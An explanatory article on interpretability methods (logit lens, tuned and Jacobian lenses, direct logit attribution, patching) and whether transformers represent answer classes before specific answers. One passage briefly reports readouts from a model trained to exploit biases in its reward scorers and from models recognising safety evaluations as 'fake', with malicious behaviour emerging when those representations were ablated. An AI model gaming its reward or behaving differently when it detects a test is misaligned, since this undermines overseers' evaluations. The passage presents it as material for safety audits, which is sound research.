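# Answer classes inside transformer language models and the logit evidence for them

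## How a transformer produces the next word, and the claim about answer classes

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model that picked up the relevant fact in training ranks "Italy" at or near the top. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used prompts of this form to study how models recall facts. The example is convenient because the right answer must be both a country and the place where the Colosseum stands.

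A model might settle both conditions at once, or it might settle them in order, so that partway through its layers it represents "some country" but not yet "Italy". The names of all countries form an *answer class*, the set of words that would be the right kind of answer to this prompt. "Italy" and "Spain" are members of the class, and "country" is its label. Whether models represent such classes before reaching an answer, and whether they need to, depends on how a transformer turns a prompt into a prediction.

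### From the prompt to a probability for "Italy"

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for experiments on model internals, gives the example that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". When an answer spans several tokens, the model's next prediction covers only the beginning, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

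Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers then revise that vector. The running vector at a token position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update, leaving out normalisation and bias terms, as

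$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention part and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP part. Unrolled, the equation makes the final vector a plain sum. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, the vector at the last word of the Colosseum prompt is the embedding of "of" plus 28 attention outputs and 28 MLP outputs. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an early signal for "country" could survive to the end or vanish on the way.

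Attention carries information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. One set of matrices determines the weights, and another determines what information the head copies. On the Colosseum prompt, a head at the final "of" could place most of its weight on "Colosseum" or "country", or divide it between them. Because heads cannot use information from later positions, the vectors at "Colosseum" are the same whether the prompt goes on to specify a country or a city. A representation of the requested class therefore has to form at a later position.

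The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies again to return to the original size. Associations with a subject enter its vector largely through the early MLP layers. Geva and colleagues took the 50 words ranked highest by the vector at the subject's last token and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP outputs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

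After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_N^{L}), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $N$ is the last position, $L$ the last layer, and $p_v$ the probability of token $v$. In an invented example with a four-word vocabulary, the logits are 4 for "Italy", 2 for "Spain", and 3 each for "Rome" and "the". "Italy" then has a probability of 53 per cent and "Spain" 7 per cent. Adding 3 to the logits of both countries raises "Italy" to 85 per cent and "Spain" to 12, while "Rome" and "the" drop from about 20 per cent each to under 2. The odds of "Italy" against "Spain" stay the same, because adding an equal amount to every logit in a class can greatly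 change the prediction but does not affect the choice between members of the class.

That arithmetic also makes classes easy to overlook. Chughtai and colleagues point to earlier work on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model has to work out that the answer should be a name, and then which name. The earlier study scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out of that difference, so the study explained how the model chooses between the names but not why it expects a name at all.

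### The parts of a factual prompt

Chughtai and colleagues divide the prompt into named parts. "Fact:" is a prefix, which they added because it slightly improved the models' performance. "The Colosseum" is the *subject*, the thing the prompt asks about, and "is in the country of" is the *relation*, what the prompt asks about the subject. The final token, "of", is part of the relation, but the model also predicts the next word from the vector at that position, so information about both the Colosseum and the request for a country has to reach it.

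They also define two sets of words. The first contains words related to the subject, which for the Eiffel Tower include "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave" as well as "France". The second contains every word that could answer the relation for some subject, such as "Pakistan", "China" and "Sudan" when the answer is a country. This second set is in effect the answer class, and the correct answer is in both sets. Among the parts of the model that favour the correct answer, they found some that raise the logits of many country names whatever the subject is.

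Information about the relation reaches the final position at earlier layers than information about the subject. Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 factual queries each, all of which the models answered correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt, over a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop at earlier layers. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

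This gives the idea of a class-first computation some initial plausibility. If information about "country of" reaches the final position before information about the Colosseum, that position could represent a country in general for a few layers. But the experiment only locates the layers at which important information moves between positions. The information from the relation might specify what to look for in the subject's vector, without raising any country above other words until the answer arrives. Geva and colleagues describe the final position as holding a query to the subject, which is different from holding a raised set of countries.

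### Patching, steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses a vector by changing the vector and observing the output. In *activation patching*, they run the model on one prompt, save an internal vector, and insert it at the corresponding place while the model processes another prompt. Lincroft and colleagues copy the state at "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, such as the average difference between states on country prompts and city prompts. *Ablation* removes a contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt.

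The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" traces the landmark, whereas replacing "the city of" with "the country of" traces the part of the model that determines which attribute to recall. They warn that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot find a mechanism for "the answer is a country", because that mechanism behaves identically in both runs. Much of the patching literature varies only the subject, so the absence of answer classes from its findings is weak evidence that they play no part.

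Patching a vector from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether the vector is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while the reverse patch tests whether the original vector was *necessary*. When either of two components can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, every single-component patch can flip a decision while no single-component ablation does. Real models also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70 per cent of what an ablation removed. If several heads each raise the logits of all the countries, removing one head may barely affect "Italy" even though the model uses the class. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists the effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity of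 steering as open questions, and a large enough push towards countries will produce a country whether or not the model ordinarily works that way.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement "The model first thinks of a country, then of Italy" combines separate claims about what an intermediate layer contains, whether the class appears before the answer, and whether the model uses the class to produce the answer.

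**The class is recoverable.** Some procedure applied to the vectors at an intermediate layer can detect that the prompt calls for a country. The procedure may be a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those vectors, or the logit lens, which applies the unembedding early. *What do your logits know?* (2026) repeats a long-standing caution that probing measures whether information is available but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Recoverability is especially easy to achieve for answer classes, because an attention head can copy the word "country" from the prompt to the final position, and a probe could succeed by detecting the copy.

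To show that the class appears before the answer, an experiment has to find a layer at which the class is recoverable and the particular member is not, so it has to measure both. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, comes close to this test. He put 2,256 questions about countries, cities, languages and sports to four models. For each answer, he averaged the internal states of the questions that received it, then checked whether a new question's state was nearest the average for its own answer. The share of questions for which it was jumped within a single layer, between 47 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. But the method compared the state for a country question only with the averages for countries. It therefore shows when Argentina becomes distinguishable from Chile, but cannot show whether the class "country" was recoverable earlier.

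If the model uses the class to reach the answer, changing the class representation should change the answer in the expected way. Rana's results on individual answers show that an answer can be recoverable from a representation even when changing that representation rarely corrects the model. At the layer before the jump, the nearest average already identified the model's answer for 28 to 35 per cent of questions, compared with 6 to 8 per cent when he shuffled the answers. Yet moving the representations of wrongly answered questions to the right answer's average corrected at most 1 per cent of them at any depth he tried before the jump. At 90 per cent of the network's depth, the same kind of move corrected 83 to 97 per cent.

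Other experiments show the same gap by removing information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's states into thousands of separate features and compared the 100 that the probe weighted most with the 100 to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, while removing an equal number that were only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent.

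Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models, with two layers of one head each, to close nested brackets. Nesting depth could be decoded from the residual stream, but deleting the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket eliminated almost all of the accuracy. Further tests suggested that the decodable directions still helped to steer attention, so calling them unused would be too strong, even for these models.

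*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) is more closely related to answer classes. It finds hierarchical concept structure in the intermediate layers of all four models it examines. It separately measures whether the extracted features contribute to the predicted word, and that result varies by model.

A model that uses an answer class also need not identify the class before the specific answer. The layers that raise the logit for "Italy", or later layers, could raise the logits for all countries and still keep "Rome" from being the top prediction. The model would then use the class without ever having a stage where it represented only "some country".

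These distinctions matter because researchers have begun to treat intermediate readings as a model's unspoken reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state disposes the model to produce now or later, and proposes the tool for safety audits. In one model trained to appease biases in the systems that scored it, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". In some safety evaluations it listed "fake" and "fictional", and the researchers found that malicious behaviour could emerge when they ablated those representations. The ablation links those words to the model's behaviour. If "country" tops the list halfway through the Colosseum prompt, it may be a step towards "Italy" or a copy of a word in the prompt that has no effect on the answer, and an auditor cannot tell which from the list alone.

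## How logits are traced back to layers and components

If a model raises the logits of all countries on the Colosseum prompt, some of its components must have written the increase into the residual stream. The final vector is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each output added to a given logit. They can then divide that amount into a part shared by the whole answer class and a part specific to one member.

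### The final vector as a sum

Each layer adds one attention output to the residual stream, but that output is itself a sum over heads. Implementations usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, so each head in effect adds its own vector. Leaving out bias terms, the vector at the last position $N$ after the last layer $L$ is

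$$x_N^{L} = e_N + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_N^{\ell,h} + m_N^{\ell}\Big)$$

where $e_N$ is the embedding of the last token, $a_N^{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_N^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final vector is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own row $u_v$ in the unembedding matrix. Without the final normalisation, the logit of "Italy" would be the dot product of its row with the final vector, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The final vector is a sum of 157 vectors, and the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit would split exactly into 157 amounts, one for each vector.

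The normalisation complicates this slightly. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which computes

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, so researchers can fold them into the vectors $u_v$, while $\beta$ turns into a constant $b_v$ for each token. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ resists this treatment, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components at once. The usual solution is to run the model, record $\sigma$ at the final position, and treat it from then on as a fixed number. With $u_v$ now standing for the folded vector,

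$$z_v = b_v + \frac{1}{\sigma}\, u_v \cdot x_N^{L}$$

The frozen $\sigma$ is the same for every component and every word, so it doesn't affect which words a component favours. It differs slightly from prompt to prompt, and Chughtai and colleagues note that a head's measured contribution therefore varies somewhat too. Freezing $\sigma$ also ignores each component's own effect on it. Removing a head changes the spread of the final vector's coordinates, which rescales all the logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares calculated contributions with the measured direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small. The discrepancy between them disappears once the researchers remove LayerNorm from the model.

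### The logit lens

The simplest use of this near-linearity is to apply the final normalisation and unembedding to the vector after an intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_N^{\ell})$$

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this method, the logit lens, with examples from GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the final vector as the intermediate vector plus everything the later layers add, and the lens as setting those additions to zero. Applied halfway through GPT-J's 28 layers, the lens gives the logits that the model would produce if the remaining 14 layers added nothing.

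The definition of a transformer doesn't guarantee that logits computed from intermediate layers will make sense. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the unembedding would then produce nonsense at every layer but the last. Ordinary transformers are less likely to do this because each layer adds to the existing vector, so leaving it mostly unchanged is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

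In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the top-ranked words tended to go from nonsense in the early layers to words of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though some stages were sometimes missing. After "model with 175", one intermediate guess was "million". The next word in the text was "billion", and the model's final prediction was a comma. "Million" is the right kind of word, but its top rank alone does not show that the model had raised the logits of number words as a class. Showing that would require checking whether the logits of "billion", "thousand" and other number words had risen too.

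The logit lens also misses information that the model holds in some other form. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the text repeats a phrase ending in "plasma". The model predicts the word correctly the second time, but the lens ranks it near the top only in the very last layers. Yet the model must have kept some record of the word in order to copy it.

### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens gives a running total. *Direct logit attribution* gives the individual amounts, by taking the dot product of one component's output with a word's unembedding vector. For a component with output $c$,

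$$s_v(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, u_v \cdot c$$

is the amount that it adds directly to the logit of $v$. Adding up these amounts for the embedding and every component up to layer $\ell$ gives the logit lens at that layer, apart from the constants $b_v$ and the fact that the lens divides by the standard deviation at layer $\ell$ instead of the final one. If the logits for countries in the lens rise sharply at layer 16, attribution can identify the heads in that layer, or the MLP, that raised them.

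A raw amount can still mislead, because a component that adds 5 to every logit in the vocabulary has no effect on the probabilities. Chughtai and colleagues therefore use mean-centred logits, which subtract the average over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$s_v(c) - \bar{s}_V(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u_v - \bar{u}_V)\cdot c$$

where $\bar{u}_V$ is the average unembedding vector. After centring, a positive number means that the component raises the word more than it raises the average word.

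Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used dot products of this kind, without the scale factor, to study sentences like the one about John buying flowers for Mary. They found three heads in GPT-2 small that attend strongly to the correct name and copy it. The more strongly a head attended to a name, the larger the dot product of its output with that name's unembedding vector (correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to. Negative contributions like these are normal in an attribution, and a model's preference for an answer can be the net result of large contributions in both directions.

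The word "direct" in the method's name is a real restriction. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits, with normalisation left out, as

$$z = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

where $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is everything that the rest of the network computes afterwards. Attribution measures only the first term. Suppose an early head copies the information that the prompt asks for a country, and a later MLP layer responds by raising "Italy", "Spain" and "Chile". The MLP receives all the credit and the head none, although the increase depends on both.

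### Dividing a head's contribution by source word

Attention heads allow one further division. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, its contribution to a logit splits into one amount per source position $k$:

$$s_v(a^{\ell,h}) = \sum_{k \le N} \frac{1}{\sigma}\, A_{N,k}\; u_v \cdot W_O W_V\, \mathrm{norm}(x_k^{\ell-1})$$

$A_{N,k}$ is the attention weight from the last position to position $k$, and $W_O W_V$ is the head's fixed matrix for reading information at one position and writing it at another. Elhage and colleagues had written attention in this form, and Chughtai and colleagues turned it into an attribution method, which they used to sort heads by whether their contributions came from the subject or the relation.

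An invented example shows why this is useful for answer classes. A head on the Colosseum prompt adds 2.0 to the logit of "Italy" and 0.9 to that of "Spain". Its attention to "Colosseum" contributes 1.2 to Italy and 0.1 to Spain, while its attention to "country" contributes 0.8 to each. The head therefore has two separate effects, one mostly specific to Italy and one that raises both countries equally. The totals alone would suggest that it mainly raises Italy and only incidentally raises Spain.

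The vector at a source position can contain information from earlier words as well as the word at that position. For example, the vector at "country" can already contain information about the Colosseum, because the model may have moved it there in an earlier layer. Chughtai and colleagues consider dividing contributions by source position mostly sensible for their short prompts but warn that it may mislead in longer ones.

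### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer encodes words in the same way as the final layer. Belrose and colleagues drop that assumption in the *tuned lens*, which first transforms the intermediate vector with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell\, x + b_\ell)$$

The offset is there because the outputs of later layers may not average to zero, so setting them to zero can remove something the network relies on. The matrix corrects for gradual changes between layers in how the network represents the same feature. Both initially leave the vector unchanged, and the researchers then train them for each layer while keeping the model fixed. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's prediction and the model's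 final prediction.

That training target affects what the lens can show about classes. Suppose a middle layer encodes the request for a country in a form that does not yet favour any country's name. A tuned lens could learn to turn this into higher logits for all countries, because that would bring its prediction closer to the model's final one. The result would show that the class is recoverable at that layer, but not that the model had already raised its members' logits. The training can also favour the answer over the steps leading to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step.

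### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also applies a matrix before the unembedding, but it derives that matrix from the model's own sensitivities. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in coordinate $i$ of a later vector for a small change in coordinate $j$ of an earlier one. For each layer, the lens uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

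The average is taken over 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ where the change is made, and every position $t' \ge t$ where it could have an effect. By default, each prompt is 128 tokens of text resembling the model's pretraining data. The researchers run the model on each prompt, compute the derivatives by backpropagation, and average the resulting matrices. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 they leave out the last layer, because including it sometimes made the results noisier. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

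Averaging over prompts keeps the effect that a vector tends to have across many contexts and discards how the model uses it in this particular one. Averaging over later positions means that a word can score highly because the vector makes the model more likely to say it at some later point, so a high score for "country" on the Colosseum prompt does not mean that "country" is a likely next word.

For the same reason, the Jacobian lens is poor at predicting the next word. Through most of Sonnet 4.5, its output is further from the model's final prediction than the logit lens's output is. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that it ranked the correct next word lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers. Its developers regard this as a feature because they want to find intermediate steps. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, it recovered that step more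 reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens, though sometimes by a modest margin. It beat them even when averaged over as few as 10 prompts.

They also tried restricting the average to $t' = t$, which leaves only the effect at the position of the change. This variant seems the more natural choice for a claim about the class of the *next* word, because it excludes effects on later words.

### Class terms and member terms

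All these methods assign scores to single words. A claim about an answer class concerns many words together, so the scores have to be combined. Let $C$ be the answer class, for example the names of all languages, and let $\bar{s}_C(c)$ be the average of $s_v(c)$ over its members. For any member $v$, the mean-centred attribution splits in two:

$$s_v(c) - \bar{s}_V(c) \;=\; \underbrace{\bar{s}_C(c) - \bar{s}_V(c)}_{\text{class term}} \;+\; \underbrace{s_v(c) - \bar{s}_C(c)}_{\text{member term}}$$

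The *class term* is how much more the component raises the logit of the average class member than that of the average word in the vocabulary. The *member term* is how much more it raises one member's logit than the class average. Member terms add up to zero across the class, so a component that raises "French" more than the average language must raise at least one other language less than the average.

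The class term is also the dot product of the component's output with a single fixed vector, $(\bar{u}_C - \bar{u}_V)/\sigma$, so calculating it for every head in a model takes little compute. The class terms of all the components add up to the class term of the final logits, apart from the constants $b_v$. The same split works for the Jacobian lens, up to its own normalisation, with $J_\ell^{\top}u_v$ in place of $u_v$.

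The two terms affect the probabilities in different ways. Under softmax, adding a component's output multiplies the odds of one word against another by $e$ raised to the difference between its contributions to the two words. Write $\kappa$ for the class term and $\mu_v$ for the member term of $v$. For two members $a$ and $b$, and for a word $w$ outside the class, the factors are

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}\ \text{changes by}\ e^{\mu_a - \mu_b}, \qquad \frac{p_a}{p_w}\ \text{changes by}\ e^{\kappa + \mu_a - (s_w - \bar{s}_V)}$$

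The class term cancels out of the first factor, so raising "Italy" and "Spain" equally left their odds unchanged in the earlier example. The term remains in the second factor, so a positive class term for languages raises the odds of "French" and "German" against "the", unless the component raises "the" just as far above the vocabulary average.

Suppose a model is asked which language people speak in France, and its vocabulary has only four words. "The" starts with a logit of 1 and the others with 0. The relation, "language spoken in", adds 3 to "French" and "German". The subject, France, adds 3 to "French" and "Paris".

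| Word | Start | From the relation | From the subject | Final logit | Final probability | Probability with the relation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 90% | 46% |
| German | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5% | 46% |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5% | 2% |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 6% |

With the relation alone, the model puts 92 per cent of the probability on languages, spread evenly among them. The subject alone would give 46 per cent each to "French" and "Paris". Adding the two contributions makes "French" the most likely answer, because it is the only word that both of them raise.

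The relation adds 3 to the average logit of the two languages and 1.5 to the average logit of the whole vocabulary, so its class term is 1.5. Its member term for "French" is zero because it raises both languages equally. The subject adds 1.5 to both averages, so its class term is zero, and its member term for "French" is 1.5. Both contributions therefore raise the mean-centred logit of "French" by 1.5. A study that attributed only the correct answer's logit would find them equally important and miss that the relation favours languages in general, while the subject favours "French" over the other language.

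Adding the relation to the subject's contribution raises the odds of the two languages together against the other two words from about 0.9 to about 18.6, a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The odds of "French" against "German" stay at 20 to 1. The class term is 1.5 rather than 3 because it subtracts the average over the whole four-word vocabulary, half of which is languages. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 50 of them languages, a component that added 3 to every language and nothing to other words would have a class term of 2.997. One that added 3 to "French" and "Paris" alone would have a class term of about 0.06 and a member term for "French" of 2.94.

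A positive class term does not show that a component is specific to the class. A head that raises every capitalised noun has positive class terms for languages, countries and cities. Showing that it raises languages in particular requires comparing its class term for languages with its class terms for related classes. Names that span several tokens are also harder to work with, so Chughtai and colleagues restricted their prompts to answers whose first token mostly identifies the whole word.

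### Why the difference between two members misses the class

Many studies do not report mean-centred logits. They score a model by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. When both words belong to the answer class, a component's contribution to this score is

$$s_a(c) - s_b(c) = \mu_a(c) - \mu_b(c)$$

and the class term has cancelled, whatever its size. In the example with four words, "French" minus "German" gives the subject a contribution of 3 and the relation a contribution of zero, so an analysis based on that score would conclude that the relation plays no part. Using "French" minus "Paris" reverses the result: the relation now contributes 3 and the subject nothing.

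Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the one about John and Mary. The correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time, but its average probability was only 49 per cent. At those odds, the other name can account for very little of the remainder, so roughly half of the probability went to words not included in the logit difference.

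When the researchers in the same study inserted a sentence that repeated the wrong name, the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, but the probability of the correct name rose from 49 to 59 per cent. Most of that gain must have come from words other than the two names. The published averages cannot show whether the extra sentence raised the logits of names in general or only of the two in the text, because either increase would cancel out in the logit difference.

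The ablation method also preserved the class signal. To test whether 26 heads were enough for the task, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. They explain that this removes the identity of the name but preserves "the fact that a head is outputting a name". They also left the MLP layers untouched. The 26 heads reproduced 87 per cent of the logit difference, but anything that raises the logits of names in general kept doing so during the test. Chughtai and colleagues accept that studying only the choice between the names is valid, provided the researchers make clear what that leaves out.

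Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how the publicly available model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports that athletes play, keeping the answer class constant. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and began every prompt with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The example improved the model's performance considerably. The researchers suspect that it cues the model to answer with a sport and raises the logits of all sports. If so, the prompt had already largely selected the class.

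They then measured each component's direct effect by replacing its output with the output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and observing the change in the logit difference between the two sports. If $c$ and $c'$ are the two outputs, the measured effect is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(c - c')\cdot(u_{\text{basketball}} - u_{\text{baseball}})$$

A contribution that raises the logits of all sports equally cancels in the first bracket of this expression because it is the same in both prompts, and in the second because it is the same for both words. The researchers note that their score ignores any constant added to all logits, which is desirable because such a constant has no effect on the output. The score also ignores a constant added only to the logits of sports, even though that constant does affect the output.

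Their simplified version of the recall mechanism has the same limit. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with the matrix of a single attention head, followed by the unembedding vectors for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent, which is strong evidence that this head extracts the athlete's particular sport. But the simplified version could output only those three sports, so it could not choose the wrong kind of word. The full model can, and the researchers observed that it put significant weight on "his/her" without the golf example. A score that compared "basketball" with "his" would show which components raise sports above words like that.

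## What it can mean for a class to be represented

A class term measures how far the members of a class rise together, which is only one way a model could represent a class. When a model is partway through processing the prompt "People in France speak", its vector might raise the scores of all language names equally. It might instead raise the score of the word "language", or encode that the answer is a language without affecting any relevant word until a later layer. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens would give different readings in each case.

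| What the vector contains | Logit of "language" | Logits of "French", "German" and "Thai" |
|---|---|---|
| The class label | High | Need not rise |
| All members of the class | Need not rise | Rise by similar amounts, giving a positive class term and small member terms |
| A class direction that no word reveals | No clear change | No clear change until a later layer converts the direction |
| A signal for the operation, such as "give the language of this country" | High only if the model encodes the operation through that word | Need not rise until a later layer applies the operation to France |

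Almost any direction in the residual stream changes some logits, because the vocabulary has more words than the stream has coordinates. A class direction makes "no clear change", and so is hidden, if its effects on the logits are small or fall on unrelated words. A probe trained on many prompts could still detect it.

Several of these possibilities can hold at once, and the same logit result can fit more than one of them. If "language" has the highest logit, the vector may contain the class, the operation or a copy of a word from the prompt. To separate a class from an operation, a researcher could compare "The capital of Australia is" with "The largest city in Australia is". Both prompts call for a city, so a pure class signal would be the same in both, but an operation signal would have to differ because the answers are Canberra and Sydney.

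### Labels that appear only on request

The Jacobian lens sometimes finds a word for the kind of answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and "fruit" was among the top words at some intermediate ones. When the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, "arithmetic" and "math" appeared, followed at later layers by "nine" and then "seven". "Fruit" is the class of "orange", but it is also nearly a copy of a word in the instruction. "Arithmetic" names the task rather than the class of the answer, which would be "number".

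Another of their tests shows an operation signal more clearly. They gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. At intermediate layers, the lens listed "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. The prompt named both strategies, so copying alone doesn't explain why only the appropriate one was strong. Swapping the two sets of directions reversed the model's choice in both cases. The possible answers were always the letters A and B, so these words described the operation rather than the class of the answer.

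A label can also be absent while the model uses the property it names. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after each of two questions. In one case, they asked for the next word, which the model could predict well only by respecting some property of the passage, such as its tense. In the other, they asked what that property was. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the lens's ten highest-ranked words.

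In one passage, the grammar called for an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model predicted "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When the model was asked for the part of speech, words like these appeared at three positions. In a passage about past events, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the text. The model's next-word predictions fit the relevant property in every case.

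The researchers conclude that the model represented and used the property under both questions, and that the question affected only whether the property's name entered the readout. The first part must be true in some form, because the model could not reliably choose an adjective without information that favoured one. But they counted only labels, and many adjectives might have risen together at the end of the passage without the word "adjective" rising. The experiment therefore shows that a missing label is weak evidence against a class, but it does not settle whether the model held the class as a hidden direction or as a set of raised members.

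The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast. The same study found that mentioning a concept could make it appear in the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so a question about parts of speech may also make grammatical terms appear. This effect would not explain how the model chose the right kind of word when no label appeared.

A model has to track the number of characters per line to continue a passage whose lines are all about equally long. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing any count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the count, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the readout. The same replacement changed the answer to 65. The line breaks were similarly unaffected across 11 passages, so the model evidently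 used the length in a form that the number words did not capture.

Most of a concept's internal representation may be hidden in this sense. The researchers built vectors for individual concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", then approximated each one with 16 of the lens's word vectors. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but this word-aligned part had most of the effect when the model had to name something. When the model was thinking of an item from a category, replacing only the word-aligned part brought a different item into the top five predictions in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when only the remainder was replaced.

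Hidden information thus seems to have little influence on what a model reports having in mind, but it can guide ordinary continuation. It is unclear whether answering a factual prompt is more like reporting or continuation. Suppressing the ten strongest word vectors at each position hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but substantially lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

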